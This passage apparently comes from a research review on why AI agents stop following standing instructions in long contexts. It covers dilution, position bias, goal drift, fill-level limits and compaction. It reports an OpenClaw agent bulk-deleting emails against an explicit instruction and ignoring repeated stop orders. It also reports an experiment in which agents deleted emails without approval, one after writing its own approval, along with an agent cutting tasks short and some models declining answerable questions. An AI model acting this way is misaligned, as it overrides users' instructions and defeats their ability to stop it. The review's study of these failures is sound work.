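Dilution happens in practice, at least in small models. In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters to name the document that answers a question. Its accuracy was 95.8% with about 45,000 tokens of documents in its context and 0.2% with about a million. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01. The researchers then scaled up the attention scores with the logarithm of the number of documents and limited how many documents some layers could attend to. Accuracy at a million tokens rose to 20%, which is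 strong evidence that dilution caused part of the drop. But they trained the model on 256 documents at a time and tested it on 10,000, so a model trained on long contexts might do much better.

A correction for dilution may also help a model find information without helping it use that information. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), logarithmic scaling at 16,000 tokens raised one model's accuracy from 92% to 98% at finding one of several planted items, but only from 17% to 19% at tracking variables through the text.

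Xiang's experiments come closest to testing dilution on an instruction. To see how long a prompt's influence lasts, Xiang gave a model two different prompts followed by the same text and measured how far apart its internal states remained. If a model attended equally to all tokens, ten times as much text would leave about a tenth of the prompt's direct influence. In most layers of the trained models, between 20% and 28% remained. The models had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the texts were at most about 2,000 tokens long.

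Xiang then artificially increased attention to a system prompt that told the model to answer only in French. The boost raised the share of outputs that stayed entirely in French from 31% to 94% in the 0.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% in the 1.5-billion-parameter version. So more attention to an instruction can improve compliance. This doesn't show that dilution caused the original failures, though, because in the larger model a constant boost worked as well as one that grew with the length of the text. The boost also increased the share of the larger model's outputs that drifted into talking about the instruction itself, from 19% to at least 56%.

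### Position in the context

In 2023, Nelson Liu and colleagues described an effect they called "lost in the middle". They gave models a question and a set of documents, only one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. The models did best when it came first or last. GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped by more than 20 points when it was in the middle. If position affected rules in the same way, a system prompt would be well placed at the start of the context, but a rule that the user added partway through a session would end up in the middle as the session went on.

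The effect is much smaller in later models. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with 20 documents, five positions for the right one and 500 questions per language. In English, the gap between the best and worst positions was 2.1 points for GPT-5.2 and 2.7 for DeepSeek-V4, compared with 6.8 for the small Qwen3-1.7B. Most models still did slightly worse in the middle, and some gaps were larger in other languages. DeepSeek-V4's was 6.2 points in Arabic. The DeepSeek models' results were more even when they reasoned at length before answering. Li and colleagues kept the number of documents fixed, so they did not test whether position matters more in a longer context.

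Researchers disagree about where the bias comes from. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) derives it from the architecture and finds it in an untrained model. Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in a paper that reuses the 2023 title *Lost in the Middle*, attribute it to training data in which some tasks reward recall of distant information and others of recent information. The two accounts are compatible if training can strengthen or weaken an existing bias, and the small gaps in recent large models suggest that it can weaken it. The pattern also varies with the model and the length of the input. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites research in which longer inputs shifted the advantage from the beginning of the text to the end. The 2023 curve is therefore a poor guide to where a current model would overlook a rule.

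### Distracting and conflicting text

Irrelevant text competes more strongly for attention when it resembles the rule. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 other tokens in the example resemble the rule closely enough to score 4 instead of 0. The rule's share would drop from 23% to about 4.5%, almost as far as if the context had gained 90,000 unrelated tokens. This would fit Gamage's finding that definitions of cloud tools did more harm than bland definitions of similar length.

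The best-known experiments on this are in *Context Rot* (2025), a report by Chroma, which builds retrieval software and so has a commercial interest in short contexts. Chroma tested 18 models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the main experiments, the researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked a question that the sentence answered, such as what writing advice the author had received from a college classmate. They used eight input lengths and 11 positions for the sentence, making 194,480 model calls in all.

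Accuracy fell as the input grew, and it fell faster when the question was worded less like the hidden sentence. Adding one distractor, such as a sentence about advice from a college professor, lowered accuracy, and adding four lowered it further. The position of the hidden sentence made no notable difference, which is more evidence against a strong middle effect in these models.

All 18 models also did better when the researchers shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays. The length and the words were the same, so length alone cannot explain the difference. Chroma does not offer an explanation, but Xiang found something similar inside small models, where a prompt's influence faded more slowly when the sentences after it were shuffled. Xiang suggests that coherent text gives the model more relevant recent material to attend to. If so, padding an agent's context with random text would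 understate how much a real session weakens an instruction, because a real session is mostly coherent work on one project.

Chroma's more realistic test used 306 questions about past chats. The models answered each question once with the full history, about 113,000 tokens, and once with only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did much better with the short version. The gap was largest for the Claude models, mainly because they tended to decline to answer when unsure. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat did not include the dates it needed, although they were there. These results support trimming the context, but trimming removed distractors as well as reducing length, so the test does not show which of the two had hurt performance.

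Only one of Chroma's tests measured how well models carried out an explicit instruction. The researchers asked models to copy a passage of 25 to 10,000 words, all identical except one. Every model got worse as the passage grew. Gemini models started to insert random words when the passage reached around 500 to 750 words, and Claude Opus 4 refused the task in 2.89% of attempts. But a longer passage also required a longer answer, so the decline could come from writing more as well as from reading more.

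Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, instead tried to remove distraction altogether. They took short problems and put filler between the evidence and the question. With essays as filler, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems word for word at 30,000 tokens, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. Replacing the essays with blank space reduced the harm but did not remove it. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it. The table shows accuracy with no filler and with 30,000 masked tokens.

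| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Adding three of 50 listed numbers | 97.0% → 47.0% | 66.0% → 32.0% |
| School maths problems | 86.1% → 66.5% | 64.5% → 49.4% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 62.8% → 41.7% | 53.8% → 42.0% |
| Writing short programs | 57.3% → 7.3% | 34.8% → 26.9% |

Neither dilution nor distraction can explain these drops, because masked tokens receive no attention. The remaining explanation is the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues suspect that training leaves models worse at handling some positions than others. In a separate test, they put the evidence right next to the question and 30,000 blank tokens before both, and accuracy still fell by up to 20 points. But the model could attend to those blanks, so dilution could have contributed to that drop. Neither test removes both the distance and the filler the model can attend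 to, so the "alone" in the paper's title is a little too strong.

The larger models in the study were much less sensitive. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on the maths problems and none on the additions, and Gemini 2.0 improved on the maths. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice questions, but its remaining score of 14.6% was below the 25% expected from guessing, so it may often have failed to give a usable answer. The researchers ran the masking test only on the two small models.

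They also tried a remedy in which the model recites the relevant evidence and then solves the problem from the recitation alone. With about 26,000 tokens of essays as filler, this raised Mistral's accuracy on the maths problems from 35.5% to 66.7%. For GPT-4o on a different benchmark, the gain was at most about 4 points.

Chroma's results and Du's are compatible. The kind of text matters, and small models can also get worse when the extra text has no content. The topic of the text can also change how a model processes the same question. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same change to a model's internal state made the model more likely to treat questions as factual in an empty context, but less likely to do so after a conversation about chakras.

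### The agent's own earlier outputs

Gamage's experiment could not rule out that agents were copying their own earlier replies, which can act as examples of following or breaking a rule.

Xiang's work shows how a model's own output can preserve part of a prompt's effect after the prompt's direct influence has faded. Small models wrote freely after prompts in different languages, and a simple classifier then tried to identify the type of prompt from a short stretch of the output. After 512 tokens, it could still identify the prompt's language more than 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but it could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail or in genre. Yet inside the model, the trace of the prompt's language faded about as fast as the trace of a single changed word. The language persisted because each new sentence continued text that was already in it. This test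 covered only three scenes, but it suggests why "answer in French" might outlast "do not delete anything until I confirm". Every French reply is another example of following the first instruction, while an agent that has not yet needed to delete anything has produced no examples of waiting for confirmation.

There is better evidence for the opposite case, in which earlier mistakes lead to more mistakes. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) measured accuracy at turn 100 while varying how many earlier answers in the history were wrong. Models did worse when the history contained more wrong answers, and larger models were no more resistant. Because the number of turns stayed the same, the extra errors came from the content of the history. Qwen3 models with extended reasoning did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found that wrong earlier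 answers could also steer models away from answers they had initially been confident about. After two such errors, GPT-4.1's normal performance on a problem barely predicted its new performance (a rank correlation of 0.13). For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the correlation was 0.52.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) reports the most direct test of a lasting instruction. The agents managed a simulated share portfolio under a system prompt that told them to minimize carbon emissions. The prompt also told them to pursue profit first, for a limited time, and then return to the main goal and sell the high-emission shares. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched back almost perfectly after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps.

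To find out why, Arike and colleagues replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token. Most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the system prompt was not the main cause. They then restored the user's messages but replaced all of the agent's replies and tool calls with random characters. Drift grew with the number of nonsense replies, which suggests that the agents were copying the pattern of their own past behavior. The researchers call this result only suggestive because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. An agent that copies nonsense also cannot trade, so it would score as drifting even if its goal were as strong as before. In a third test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet took over histories written by GPT-4o mini and sometimes invested against its goal, which it had never done when continuing its own histories.

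Newer models resist drift better when they start from scratch, but they can still inherit it from an existing history. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), most of the newer models kept to their goal in the basic version of a similar test. Most of them drifted when they continued a history that contained a goal switch. Only GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning kept to their goal throughout. Each result is an average of only five runs.

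### From retrieval to standing instructions

Apart from those with the French prompt and the trading agents, these experiments test whether a model can find or use information when a question specifies what to look for. An agent following a standing instruction gets no question pointing it to the rule. Applying the retrieval results to standing instructions assumes that the agent has to find the rule again before each relevant action, and that it does so much as it finds a fact on request.

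If that is true, retrieval tests may understate the problem. Chroma found that accuracy fell faster when the question was worded less like the hidden sentence, and a planned shell command may look little like the rule that forbids it. But developers train models to give instructions special weight, which a planted fact does not get, and nearly all of Xiang's measurements of fading influence used models without that training. Even a model that finds the rule may not follow it. The models Zhu and Yuan tested could usually state the rule they had just broken, much as Llama could recite problems it then got wrong.

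These studies also do not show how much each cause contributes when a current agent breaks a rule. Training studies could help, but an improvement after training does not by itself identify the cause. *HIPO* (2026), which trains models to follow system prompts more closely, compares their attention before and after training but cautions that attention weights are not strict proof of causation.

These causes call for different remedies. Deleting old test output should help against dilution, and repeating the rule near the end of the context should help against both dilution and poor position. Neither remedy removes the agent's own repeated violations of the rule, which stay in the context as examples until someone edits or compacts the history or starts a new session.

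## Is there a safe fill level?

Many developers try to keep agents following instructions by limiting how full the context window gets. The popular limits are 40%, 50% and 60% of the window, or about 100,000 tokens regardless of window size. None of them comes from an experiment on following instructions. Most are based on the habits and impressions of people who worked with coding agents in 2025, and the one published measurement in this range is of reading comprehension in a small model. Agents may well follow instructions less reliably late in a session, but other things have also changed by then, so the fill level may not be the cause.

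### Share, tokens and steps

During an ordinary session, the share of the window in use, the number of tokens in the context, and the number of steps that build on earlier results all rise together. An agent that has filled half of a 200,000-token window has also accumulated 100,000 tokens and may have taken 60 steps. If it then breaks a rule, it is impossible to tell from that session alone which of the three was responsible.

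An experiment could separate them by comparing compliance across four conditions, with the same standing instruction and the same final decision in every session.

| Condition | Steps | Tokens in context | Window | Fill level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% |
| B | 20 | 100,000 | 1 million | 10% |
| C | 20 | 20,000 | 200,000 | 10% |
| D | 60 | 100,000 | 200,000 | 50% |

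Of the three quantities, A and B differ only in fill level, B and C only in the number of tokens, and A and D only in the number of steps. The added text would have to be the same kind throughout, since some kinds distract more than others. No published study seems to have run all four conditions.

One reason to expect little difference between A and B is that a model computes its response from the tokens it receives, and the provider's maximum length does not normally enter into the computation. The fill level could still matter indirectly if the harness compacts the history near the limit, the provider serves a differently trained version of the model for longer windows, or the model estimates how much room it has left and changes its behavior.

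Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, encountered the last of these. Its *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) describes a model that took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished when it estimated that its window was nearly full, even with plenty of room left. Its estimates of the remaining space were precise but consistently too low. The problem went away when the developers turned on the million-token window but capped use at 200,000 tokens. This is close to a comparison of A with B, and it suggests that perceived fill level can affect an agent's work. But Cognition published no figures for the effect, and its report concerns unfinished tasks in one model from 2025.

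Comparisons between models give little support to a single safe fill percentage for all models. Hexaware's *Your Context Window Is Lying to You*, a consultancy's summary of a 2026 benchmark called LOCA-bench, compares agents working with 128,000 tokens of material. GPT-5.2, with a 400,000-token window, beat Gemini 3 Flash, whose window is more than twice as large. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose window was nearly full, scored only 10.7%. The fill level may have caused the low score, or DeepSeek may be a weaker model. In the padding experiments, Grok 4 Fast was already failing at 5% of its advertised window.

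### Where the percentages come from

The 40% and 60% figures appear together in *Advanced Context Engineering for Coding Agents* (Horthy, 2025). Dex Horthy founded HumanLayer, which sells tools for working with coding agents. His team splits a job into research, planning and implementation, writes the results of each phase to a file and starts the next with a fresh context. They aim to keep the window 40% to 60% full, depending on the difficulty of the problem. The essay's evidence is what the team accomplished, such as a bug fix that the maintainers of a 300,000-line codebase accepted by the next morning. It doesn't compare the same work at different fill levels, and Horthy also credits careful human review for the results.

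In a talk later that year, *No Vibes Allowed*, Horthy called the region where results get worse the "dumb zone" and put its start at around 40% for Claude Code. *Context Engineering* (2025), a developer's account of applying the advice, quotes him as saying that "you're going to start to see some diminishing returns depending on your task". Horthy also said that the threshold varies with the model and the task. Roche's article about the talk, also titled *No Vibes Allowed*, makes a stronger claim without these qualifications, reporting that Horthy's team "found" a sharp degradation at about 40% of capacity.

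The 50% version appears in Dietert's slides *Slop is a Skill Issue*, which draw heavily on HumanLayer's material. One slide shows "40% 50% is a good guideline", apparently with the 40% crossed out, and adds that it depends on task complexity. The slides give no data to support the change.

A separate 60% figure comes from *Context Window Management*. Crosley tracked token use in 50 Claude Code sessions and reports that quality consistently declined when the window was roughly 60% full. Signs of decline included forgetting instructions and repeating suggestions the user had already rejected, which makes this figure more relevant to compliance than most of the others. However, Crosley doesn't explain how the sessions were scored, give results for individual sessions or say how often the same mistakes happened below 60%. A developer who expects trouble late in a session may also be quicker to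 notice it there.

Crosley's main example also points to a different cause. In one session, the agent started by making precise edits across eight modules, but after 90 minutes it was looking at one file at a time. Crosley's explanation is that compaction had removed what the agent had read earlier about the architecture. If so, the agent failed because it had lost that information, and a fuller context might have helped.

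All these percentages date from when Claude Code's usual window was 200,000 tokens, of which about 170,000 were usable. In that window, 40% to 60% meant roughly 70,000 to 120,000 tokens. Applying the same percentages to a million-token window raises the limit about fivefold, without any evidence that the new model can handle the extra tokens.

### How 100,000 tokens became a limit

HumanLayer noticed this problem when Claude Opus 4.6 arrived with a million-token window. Kyle (2026) explains in *Long-Context Isn't the Answer* that the company's tool used to warn users at around 40% of the 168,000 tokens available to Claude Sonnet, which "came out to about 100k tokens". The company then fixed the warning for long-window models at 100,000 tokens, or 10% of the new window. But 40% of 168,000 is about 67,000, and 100,000 is about 60%, the top of Horthy's original range.

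The company made the change because Opus 4.6 seemed to follow instructions less precisely than its predecessor. Over a couple of weeks, the team saw it ignore design documents and disobey simple instructions, especially in longer contexts. Kyle doesn't say how often this happened. The team also saw the problem at lengths it had previously considered safe, so part of the difference must have come from something other than a full context, such as the model itself or the way the team prompted it, which a limit of 100,000 tokens would not fix.

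The two versions of the rule then merged. Notes on a 2026 workshop by Matt Pocock, who teaches programming with AI, quote a limit of "around sort of 40% or around 100K" tokens and credit Horthy with popularizing the idea. The two limits are equal only in a 250,000-token window. *Don't trust large context windows* (Garrit, 2026) takes the 100,000-token cutoff from a video of that workshop and applies it to windows of any size. Pocock's written definition, *Smart zone*, instead puts the decline at 125,000 to 150,000 tokens on frontier models, "though this is debated", and describes it as gradual.

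The 100,000-token figure also has earlier sources. In June 2025, Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about LLMs, quoted the forum comment that coined the term "context rot". The commenter had noticed the effect at around 100,000 tokens with Gemini 2.5. Google's technical report on the same generation of models, as quoted by Breunig (2025) in *DeepMind Shows Us the Messy Reality of Agent Building*, describes a similar effect in an agent playing Pokémon. Well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat actions from its history instead of making new plans. This is the best-documented source for the figure, but it describes one agent in one game, where the number of steps grew along with the number of tokens. It also concerns planning rather than instruction-following, although an agent that repeats past actions might also repeat past violations.

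Only five months earlier, the developer of aider, another coding tool, had put the limit much lower. In a comment that Willison (2025) reproduced, the developer wrote that every model, including GPT-4o and a version of Claude Sonnet, seemed to get confused above about 25,000 to 30,000 tokens, and that models then "stop obeying their system prompts". The evidence was the developer's experience and complaints from users. Both estimates are informal, but the gap between them is a reason not to treat any number from 2025 as a property of language models in general.

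### A measured threshold in one small model

*Intelligence Degradation in Long-Context LLMs* (Wang, Min and Zou, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model with a window of about 128,000 tokens, has a threshold at 43.2% of its window, beyond which its answers get much worse. The model answered 1,000 questions about texts of different lengths, and each answer received a score from 0 to 1 for its overlap with a reference answer. The average score held at around 0.56 until the text filled 40% of the window, then dropped to 0.30 at 50% and did not recover.

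The researchers used each text at its natural length to avoid altering it, so the questions at different lengths were about different texts. The short passages came from the SQuAD dataset and the full-length stories from NarrativeQA. The drop happened among the stories, and the longer stories might simply have harder questions. The reported lengths are also inconsistent, because the paper gives the SQuAD passages an average length of 1,000 tokens, which is less than 1% of the window, but places them at 5% to 10%.

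The paper makes the threshold look more certain than it is. Five methods of locating it agreed closely, but four of them used the same filtering steps, which limited the search for a peak to between 30% and 60% of the window. Wang and colleagues also cite as support a theoretical prediction of 49%, which they derive from the way the model encodes token positions. That encoding repeats after 62,832 tokens. Their formula multiplies this length by 0.4 to 0.5, which would put the threshold at about 19% to 24% of the window. The formula gives 49% only if that factor is left out.

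Even if the drop is real, it could depend on the percentage of the window filled (43.2%) or on the number of tokens (about 55,000). The experiment used only one model and one window size, so it cannot distinguish between the two. It also did not test standing instructions.

### What the model developers report

Anthropic's best-practices guide warns that performance degrades as the context window fills, while its April 2026 post calls the impact "slight". Neither gives a threshold or a token range. A figure of 300,000 to 400,000 tokens has circulated with copies of the post, but it does not appear in the version on Anthropic's website.

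Anthropic's launch announcement, *1M context is now generally available for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6*, makes the most confident claim, that the context clearing long work used to require is "no longer needed". Yet the best-practices guide still tells users to clear the context between unrelated tasks. The announcement supports its claim with a score of 78.3% on MRCR v2, which tests whether a model can pick out the right one of several similar items in a very long conversation. That was the best result among leading models at the time, but well short of perfect. The announcement also quotes a customer who raised the limit from 200,000 to 500,000 tokens and found that the agent used fewer tokens overall. HumanLayer had the opposite experience with the same model, and neither company published data that could settle the matter.

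These statements can all be true if the decline is small for most tasks and larger for some. "Slight" could describe an average over many tasks, while a user with one important rule cares about when the agent fails to follow it. Without the measurements behind the statements, users cannot tell how large the decline is for their own instructions.

Retrieval has improved a great deal since then. In September 2026, Willison reported OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra on a retrieval test with eight planted items. The model scored 100% with 256,000 to 512,000 tokens in its context and 96.3% with 512,000 to a million. A cutoff at 100,000 tokens is out of date, at least for this kind of retrieval. But the test doesn't measure whether a model follows instructions, so it doesn't establish a safe fill level for standing instructions.

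### Do steps matter more than length?

Another possibility is that agents fail late in a session because they have done more, whatever the size of the context. Shubhra Mittal of Microsoft AI tested this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (September 2026). The starting point is a simple law. If an agent gets each step right with probability *r*, and a task requires *H* steps that must all be right, then

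$$P(\text{success}) = r^H$$

With *r* = 0.98, the agent completes 82% of 10-step tasks but only 13% of 100-step tasks. The law assumes that *r* stays constant, that errors are independent and that the agent cannot repair a mistake. The last assumption is pessimistic for coding agents, which can run tests and fix what they broke.

The same arithmetic applies to standing instructions. An agent that follows a rule 98% of the time has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 opportunities without a violation, even if its compliance rate never changes. A violation late in a long session is therefore not evidence that the context had become too full. Splitting those 100 opportunities across ten sessions would still produce two violations on average, unless the agent complied more often in short contexts.

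Mittal tested nine models, ranging from 1.2 billion to 671 billion parameters, on four kinds of artificial task. In three of the tasks, the model receives operations one after another and must track account balances, follow a variable through a series of assignments, or apply edits to a short string. In the fourth, the model follows a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link to find the next. A program checked every answer, and the analysis covers 10,664 attempts.

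For the first three kinds of task, the study compared three conditions with the same operations:

- **Natural:** the agent gets one operation per turn and sees the full history.
- **Compressed:** the agent gets one operation per turn but sees only recent history and a carried-over record of the current state.
- **Padded:** the agent gets all the operations in a single turn. Despite the name, this condition adds no filler.

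Success declines more steeply under compression, with a slope of -0.69, compared with -0.44 in the natural condition and -0.40 in the padded one. The slope is the change in the logarithm of the odds of success each time the number of steps doubles. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time at two steps would succeed about 41% of the time at 32 steps under the natural slope, and about 20% under the compressed slope. The difference between those two slopes is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.000003). The natural and padded slopes do not differ significantly.

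The hidden-chain task produced the steepest falls. The table shows the share of successful attempts in the natural condition.

| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 73% | 7% | 13% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
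| Claude 3 Haiku | 100% | 47% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |

All the percentages are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests about 15 attempts per cell, so small differences mean little. The large falls are clear, but they do not follow the law very well. Qwen2.5 72B succeeded 87% of the time at eight steps. With constant reliability, it should have succeeded about 76% of the time at 16 steps, but it succeeded only 13% of the time. The law fit best of the three curves tested in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task, but that does not mean it fit well. The study also found that reliability was not constant. In long attempts, accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last.

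### Problems with the step-count explanation

Mittal concludes that the number of steps, not the length of the context, drives the decline. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that shortening the history in this way made the agents worse. The paper acknowledges that compression removed the agent's own earlier reasoning, which it may have needed for later steps. A better test would remove only text that the agent could not need, or check that the shortened history still contained everything required to finish.

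The study also has no condition that adds text while keeping the number of steps the same. The padded condition changes the number of turns used to deliver the operations, so it doesn't test the effect of 50,000 tokens of old test output. The paper gives no token counts, but 32 short operations would normally come to far less than the 100,000 tokens at which people set their limits. Length could have little effect at this scale but a large effect in longer contexts. Gamage, by contrast, found that tokens predicted rule-breaking better than turns did, although the added tool definitions make that result harder to interpret.

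Most of the models were small or old. The three proprietary ones, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, were budget models even at release. According to Anthropic's April post, a single session can now build a complete web application from scratch more reliably. That takes far more than 16 steps, so the collapse in the table is a poor guide to where a current agent would fail.

Nearly all the results concern task success. The one exception concerns whether the agent followed the instruction to use the required format. In 21% of attempts, the agent produced at least one response that the program could not read as a valid action. The share of attempts with such an error rose with the number of steps, but it would rise even if the error rate per response stayed the same, because longer attempts contain more responses. The study does not report the error rate per response by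 step.

The paper's best-known numbers also seem inconsistent. It reports a mean reliability per step of 0.61 and says it uses this and the law to project success on longer tasks. It projects 42% success at eight steps, but 0.61 to the eighth power is about 2%. Averaging over very different models and tasks could explain the gap. Suppose that a quarter of the 36 combinations have perfect reliability, a quarter have 0.95 and half have about 0.245. Their mean is 0.61, and averaging their separate success rates gives nearly the same figures as the paper.

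| Steps | Projection in the paper | 0.61 to the power of the steps | Average over the unlike combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 1.9% | 42% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 37% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 34% |
| 30 | 30% | less than 0.001% | 30% |
| 100 | 24% | practically zero | 25% |

The mix is invented, and others would fit too, but it shows that the projections need not come from a calculation error. They would, however, mean something different from what the paper suggests. In this example, the 25% at 100 steps comes almost entirely from combinations that never fail, while the rest have practically no chance of success. Hardly any agent would have a success rate near 25%, so a developer could not use the figure to plan a session. The example is also hard to reconcile with the paper's claim that no model is perfectly reliable on any task that isn't trivial for it.

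### What a limit can be based on

Measuring fill as a percentage makes sense when the size of the window itself matters. The harness has to leave room for the model's response, and HumanLayer reserves 32,000 of 200,000 tokens for it. A user may also want to compact the history before the harness does so automatically. Claude Code does this at about 95%, according to Crosley. If a model rushes when it estimates that little space is left, as Sonnet 4.5 did, its developer has a reason to keep the fill level down or enable a larger window.

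A limit meant to protect a standing instruction should be set in tokens, for a particular model and kind of work, by testing that instruction. A developer could take real session histories of, say, 20,000, 100,000 and 300,000 tokens, add the same decision at the end of each and count how often the agent complies. Detecting a fall from 95% to 85% with reasonable confidence takes about 140 trials at each length, which is a lot for one developer but easy for a company that sells an agent. If the agent already breaks the rule at 20,000 tokens, no limit will make it safe. Compliance might also decline gradually with no obvious cutoff, in which case the limit depends on how serious a violation would be.

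Without such a test, 100,000 tokens is a reasonable point at which to check whether an agent still follows its instructions, though there is no good evidence that staying below it is safe or that going above it is unsafe. A very low limit has drawbacks too, because an agent that starts over has to reread files, and one that compacts more often gives the summarizing model more chances to drop a rule.

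## What happens to instructions when the history is summarised?

Compaction, in which a harness replaces old history with a summary, can delete a standing instruction. A rule that the user gave in conversation may survive only if the summarizing model copies it into the summary. In the published tests it usually did not, and agents that had lost a rule broke it in more than a third of cases. Harnesses can prevent most of this with little overhead by storing rules separately from the text they summarize. Even so, an agent sometimes breaks a rule it has just been reminded of.

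### How compaction works

Compaction starts when the history approaches the model's limit. If $\ell(H)$ is the length of the history in tokens and $L$ is the limit, the harness compacts once

$$\ell(H) \geq \alpha L$$

where $\alpha$ is a fraction that the developer chooses. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and a 128,000-token window, the trigger is 102,400 tokens. Some harnesses set a token count directly. Codex's defaults in late 2025 were 180,000 tokens for some models and 244,000 for others, according to badlogic (2025), in *Context Compaction Research*, a developer's survey of four coding agents. Pi, the coding agent made by Earendil, checks the length after each turn and also compacts mid-turn if a request overflows the window. Users of either agent can start compaction themselves by typing "/compact".

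The harness then has a model write a summary. Under the Codex prompt, which badlogic copied from the public source code, this is a handoff summary for another model that will resume the task. It should include progress and decisions, "important context, constraints, or user preferences", the remaining steps, and any data needed to continue. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reproduces Pi's prompt in full. It is a template with one fixed heading for constraints and preferences, and others for the goal, progress, key decisions, next steps and critical context. Both prompts mention the user's rules, but most of each is about continuing the task.

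Finally, the harness builds a new, shorter context. The table compares Pi with the method that Codex used in late 2025.

| Part of the context | Pi | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt, tool definitions, instruction files | Stay in place | Reloaded |
| Older messages and tool results | Replaced by the summary | Replaced by the summary |
| Recent history | About 20,000 tokens kept word for word, or 5 to 20 turns | The user's recent messages kept word for word, up to 20,000 tokens |

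*OpenAI Codex 上下文压缩源码剖析*, a Chinese-language analysis of the Codex source code, adds that automatic compaction reinserts the initial context just before the user's last message. A rule in an instruction file therefore comes back after compaction. The rules at risk are those the user typed during the session or the agent read in a document.

The last row affects how long a rule typed by the user is kept word for word. In Codex, the rule would stay intact until the user had typed another 20,000 tokens, which could take days of short requests. Pi's allowance covers the whole recent conversation, so reading a few large files could push the same rule into the part that the model summarizes.

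For OpenAI's own models, Codex now sends the history to a server, which returns a shorter list that includes an encrypted item, as Bolin explains. Users cannot read that item to check whether a rule survived. Codex still uses the older, readable method for models from other providers, according to *Mastering Context Compaction in Codex CLI* (2026). GitHub's Copilot agent saves each summary as a numbered checkpoint that the user can open.

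### The inbox incident

On February 23, 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, described losing control of OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. Yue had asked it to check an inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, adding "don't action until I tell you to". It started deleting emails in bulk. Willison reproduced Yue's posts, which include a screenshot of the agent running a command to trash everything from before February 15 that was not on its list of emails to keep. Over about two minutes, Yue wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but the agent carried on, and Yue had to run to the computer hosting it.

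According to Yue, the inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost the original instruction. Goldman (2026) reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* that the same workflow had run for weeks on a small test inbox. That fits Yue's explanation, since a small inbox might never have filled the window.

This is one user's account, and nobody else can confirm that the rule was missing without seeing the summary. Losing the original instruction also does not explain why the agent ignored three new orders to stop. The harness may not have passed them to the model while it was busy, or the model may have disregarded them. Reports of the damage also differ. Goldman writes that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says only that it "attempted to delete emails".

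### An experiment with 460 emails

Wang and colleagues based an experiment on the incident. Their agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and had tools to list, read and delete emails in an inbox of 460, or about 157,000 tokens. The user asked the agent to suggest what to delete, but not to act until told to. When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using Pi's prompt, which OpenClaw also uses. The user, which was scripted, then sent "Keep going" or a similar message, and never approved a deletion.

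The agent deleted no emails before compaction, but afterwards it deleted at least one in 30 of 100 sessions. In one of those sessions, the summary had changed the request for suggestions into a task to delete promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

The rule survived compaction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 (8%) and in 28 of the 75 that lost the rule (37%). Losing the rule therefore made a violation much more likely, though most of these sessions had no violation.

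Those 100 sessions are not independent, because the researchers ran the agent up to compaction only 20 times, then continued each run five times, using a different phrase each time. "None before compaction" therefore describes 20 runs, and an agent that deleted emails in 10% of runs would still get through 20 without a deletion about one time in eight. Some of the deletions could also have come from working longer, since no agent continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction. But longer work is unlikely to be the main cause, because agents with and without the rule both kept working, and those without it did much worse.

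When the scripted user restated the rule right after compaction, the number of sessions with deletions fell sharply, to 13. In one of these, the agent itself wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool in the same response, and eventually deleted eight emails. Even after a reminder, an agent sometimes deletes emails if it can do so without a separate approval step.

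### How often a rule survives

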